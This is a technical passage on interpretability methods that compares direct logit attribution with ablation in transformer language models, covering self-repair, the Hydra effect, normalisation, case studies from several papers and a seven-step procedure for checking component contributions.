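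This last test shows that the contribution is constant, not that later heads erase it. A constant contribution that nothing erased would also pass, and it would still raise the logit of "bottom". The evidence for erasure comes from the earlier experiment, where the six heads stopped opposing the first head once they could no longer read its output.

All of this concerns one head in one small model, but partial cancellation seems to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average similarity was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this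 pattern on average. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the correction is a response to the earlier layer's output. The models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout.

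In an attribution, the terms of neighbouring layers may therefore each look larger than their joint contribution. It is unclear how much this affects any one logit, because the similarity compares whole vectors and the cancelled part may be nearly orthogonal to the target token's unembedding vector. The opposition is also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas the largest direct contributions usually come later.

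### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a component usually hurts a prediction by less than the component's direct contribution. This is unexpected, since ablation may also disrupt later computation. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention block and MLP, they measured the direct effect on the most likely token's logit and the change in that logit after resample ablation. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

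To find out why, they recomputed every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated the attention block of layer 18, the attention block of layer 20 contributed much more than before (backup), while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit now lowered it less (reduced erasure). McGrath and colleagues named the backup response after the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

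Across 1,209 prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the size of a block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation. Other attention blocks provided more of the compensation in earlier layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads they found in GPT-2 Small. The Chinchilla model also showed backup but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still play a part in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues used a single type of prompt and ablated whole attention blocks, which disturbs the model much more than removing one head.

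### Self-repair and the part played by normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This definition includes both backup and reduced erasure.

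"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" used a million tokens of text for most models and examined the effect of ablating each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed partial self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model made up for some of the lost effect. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, so that removing a head with a positive contribution raised the logit. For some heads, the direct effect and the result of ablation had no clear relation. An analyst therefore can't convert contributions into total effects by multiplying them by a constant.

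Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other components. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP in a layer both read the same stream, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. These heads still showed self-repair, because the normalisation rescales what remains after ablation. A small rescaling can offset most or all of the head's lost contribution. Suppose the correct token's logit is 20 and the ablated head contributed 0.5. If the original normalisation scale is 1.02 times the new one, the logit falls by only 0.11 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.03, the logit rises by about 0.09.

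For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream because the head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda expect this especially where the head's direct effect is large, since other components probably support the same token there. Their choice of tokens may therefore make normalisation look more important than it is on average.

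"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that normalisation makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere the paper describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and it warns against treating the figure as precise. It recommends freezing the normalisation scale, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation.

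Much of the remaining repair comes from a few MLP neurons erasing less. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in its last MLP, but for one head, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens. So an analyst usually can't identify a single erasing neuron once and correct for it on every prompt.

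It isn't settled why models do this. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may reduce whatever error is left in the stream's current estimate of the answer, so a later head would do a job that an earlier one had left undone. Some heads do contribute less when their own output is added to their input, which fits this explanation. But induction heads don't seem to get repaired.

### Agreement in a Sudoku model

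Attribution and ablation sometimes agree well. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku, in which a digit may appear only once in any row, column or box. Each token places one digit in one cell. Direct logit attribution suggested that certain middle-layer heads each check part of the grid. For example, when a column already contained a digit, the head responsible for that column lowered the logits for placing that digit there again.

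If a head lowers the logits of illegal placements only in its own part of the grid, removing the head should raise them there and nowhere else. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on three heads by replacing each one's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles.

| Head | Part of the grid | Change in illegal placements there | Change in a similar part elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
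| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The ablations confirm what the heads do and where, even though several later layers could have compensated. They are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, and three clear examples don't show how often attribution would have been wrong for the other heads.

A second test concerned 91 neurons in the last MLP, each active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Kniazev and Fijalkow projected the neurons' output weights onto the unembedding vectors and found an average value of 3.00 for placements in the neuron's own cell and −0.02 for placements in other empty cells. Then, on 1,000 boards where two cells each had one possible digit, they ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit for that placement fell by 11.4, and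 the logit for the other cell's placement rose by 0.7.

The 3.00 comes from the weights alone. A neuron's contribution on a given board also depends on its activation, which multiplies the we‌ight-based figure, so an activation of about 4 would explain why the 11.4 is so much larger. This is plausible because the selected neurons' activations were at least 3 higher in this situation than in others. The experiment is also an easy test for attribution, because only the final normalisation comes after the last MLP.

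The choice of foil matters here as well. Each neuron boosts all nine digits for its cell almost equally, so it contributes almost nothing to the logit difference between two digits in the same cell. The neuron determines which cell the model fills next. Earlier layers determine the digit and already rank the right one first 98.8% of the time.

### Disagreement in both directions

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, got a less tidy result when they looked for the source of sign errors in larger models' mathematics. They collected solutions to determinants and to integrals requiring integration by parts, in which a model had written one plus or minus sign wrongly but done the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each solution up to that sign and split the logit difference between the sign the model wrote and the opposite sign into contributions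 from the model's components. Then they removed components and measured how the difference changed.

| Head | Task | Contribution to the lead | Change in the lead when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46 (+0.01 when repeated) |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | Integrals | +3.99 | −0.23 (−0.04 when repeated) |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 5 | Integrals | About 0 | −1.01 |
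| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 4 | Integrals | −0.01 | +1.36 |

The Phi head had the largest contribution of any head in the study, but removing it had very little effect. Removing the Gemma heads changed the lead by more than a logit, even though they had no measurable direct contribution. On a second set of problems, the Gemma effects were about half as large, at −0.45 and +0.51, but ablating control heads had no effect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Gemma heads act only through later MLPs.

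Layer 60 is the second-to-last of Gemma's 62 layers, so few components remain for such an influence to pass through. A simpler explanation, also worth ruling out, is that the head's output was projected from before Gemma 3's extra normalisation step, which could make its contribution look much too small. Agarwal and colleagues checked that the heads' contributions add up to the attention block's, but that check would succeed even if both were calculated without this step.

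Attribution was more useful for the MLPs when Agarwal and colleagues tested them in groups. They chose a set of late layers with large contributions and removed the part of each MLP's output along a single "sign direction" in the stream. They did this for one layer at a time, for the whole set, and for 40 random sets of five layers. The table shows how much the wrong sign's lead changed on problems they had not used to choose the layers.

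| Model and task | Most effective single layer | Chosen set | Average random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, integrals | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Phi-4, determinants | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |

In Qwen, the five layers' separate effects can total at most 5 × 0.46 = 2.3, less than the effect of removing them together. We would expect this if each layer can partly replace the others. Testing only single layers would have made all five look unimportant.

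Phi fails the test because ablating random layers did more damage than ablating the chosen ones. Mean-ablating the 15 layers with the largest contributions lowered the determinant lead by only 1.34, compared with a typical lead of 17.8. Other layers may have compensated. Mean ablation also preserves a layer's average output, so if the average came from similar problems, any contribution common to them would have remained.

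Agarwal and colleagues changed their interpretation after running the same removals on correct answers. In Mistral-Small, removing the chosen layers' output along the sign direction weakened correct signs in determinants, most of which were minuses, by 3.02 on average. In Llama's integrals, where most of the correct signs were pluses, the removal had almost no effect. The layers therefore seem to push the prediction toward a minus sign whether or not it is correct, although the wrong answers alone might have suggested that they specifically cause errors.

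### A procedure for checking contributions

These cases suggest a series of checks, from the cheapest to the most demanding.

1. **Check the sum.** Compare the total of the contributions with the model's logit or logit difference. A mismatch points to a mistake in the calculation, so fix it before interpreting anything.

2. **Run a matched prompt without the task.** If a component contributes the same amount there, it behaves like a bias, as the first-layer components did when Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK. It may still affect the logit, but it doesn't explain how the model did the task.

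3. **Ablate the main components one at a time.** Use mean or resample ablation, once with the final scale frozen and once with it recomputed. If the effect matches the contribution only when the scale is frozen, normalisation caused the gap. If the effect is smaller either way, later components responded. A negative contribution that shrinks towards zero indicates erasure, and a positive one that grows indicates backup. An effect larger than the contribution means that the component works mainly through others. Include some components with small contributions, since Gemma's heads would otherwise go unnoticed.

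4. **Ablate control components.** First take the same number of random components from similar layers. If they do as much damage, the experiment has measured how fragile the model is. Then take components whose contributions are equally large and have the same sign, but which should not be involved in the proposed mechanism. If removing these hurts as much, the size of the contributions explains the damage and the mechanism remains unproven. For the same reason, Gema and colleagues tested their retrieval heads on tasks that need no retrieval.

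5. **Ablate the components as a group.** A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate ones indicates redundancy. A smaller one suggests that the components work in sequence, so that removing any one already stops the others. If the joint effect is also small, components outside the group can do the work.

6. **Repeat on several prompts with different right answers.** If a component keeps supporting the same token when that token is no longer the answer, its push is constant, like that of the head in GELU-4L. If the results vary widely, report the spread along with the average, which may not describe any single prompt.

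7. **For an answer of several tokens, ablate at each step.** Keep the answer fixed and ablate the component at one predicting position at a time, then at all of them together. A difference between the two results means that the component also acts through the vectors it changes at earlier positions.

Suppose ablating a head at every position lowers the log-probability of an answer's first token by 2 bits and its second by 1.5 bits. By the chain rule, the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 3.5 bits. If ablating the head only at the position that predicts the second token lowers that token's log-probability by 0.5 bits, then the other 1 bit comes from the ablation at earlier positions, which changes the vectors that later heads use. The split at the second step can't show this 1 bit, because it treats the vectors from earlier positions as given.

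The logit difference or log-probability is a better measure for these tests than whether the answer changes. Phi's logit difference on determinants was so large that a combined removal lowered it by 6.7 without changing its sign in any case, so counting changed answers would have shown no effect.

Few studies carry out all seven checks, and a quick exploration may not need to. The sum and matched-prompt checks take almost no extra computation. Ablating GPT-2 Small's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 further runs per prompt. A large model with more heads needs more runs, so it makes sense to test only the components with the largest contributions and a random sample of the rest.

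### The reply that attribution answers a narrower question

One can argue that none of this counts against direct logit attribution. The method correctly measures how much each component contributed directly to a token's logit in one run, and in that run the Phi head did add 2.89 to the lead. The effect of removing the head is a separate question, because it concerns a different run.

Ablation is also not necessarily a better measure of importance than other methods. It can put the model into states that no text would produce, and its results depend on what replaces the ablated activation. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant if other components fully compensate for its removal, or important but replaceable. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit the block that acted in the original run or the ones that would have compensated for its loss. If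 the goal is to explain what produced this output, it makes more sense to credit the block that acted, and ablating that block alone would hide its contribution.

The reply works well for backup but less well for erasure. Suppose head A writes 5 and head B cancels 4 of it, while in a second, otherwise identical model A writes 105 and B cancels 104. If no other component reads what A writes, the two models give the same output on every prompt, yet A's contribution is 21 times as large in the second. The size of the contribution reflects how the two heads split the computation and doesn't measure how much of the prediction is due to A.

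Treating A and B as one unit solves this, since their joint contribution is 1 in both models. One way to do this, based on Janiak and colleagues' method, is to measure the part of B's output that depends on A and add it to A's own contribution. Finding out what B responds to requires an intervention, because two terms of opposite sign may be unrelated.

Analysts usually use contributions to decide which heads retrieve a fact or which layer caused an error. These are claims about what would happen if a component behaved differently, not only about what it wrote directly. Direct attribution is a fast way to find candidates for such claims, particularly in the last layers, where little can come between a component and the logits. However, the sign-error study shows that it can suggest the wrong head and miss heads that matter.
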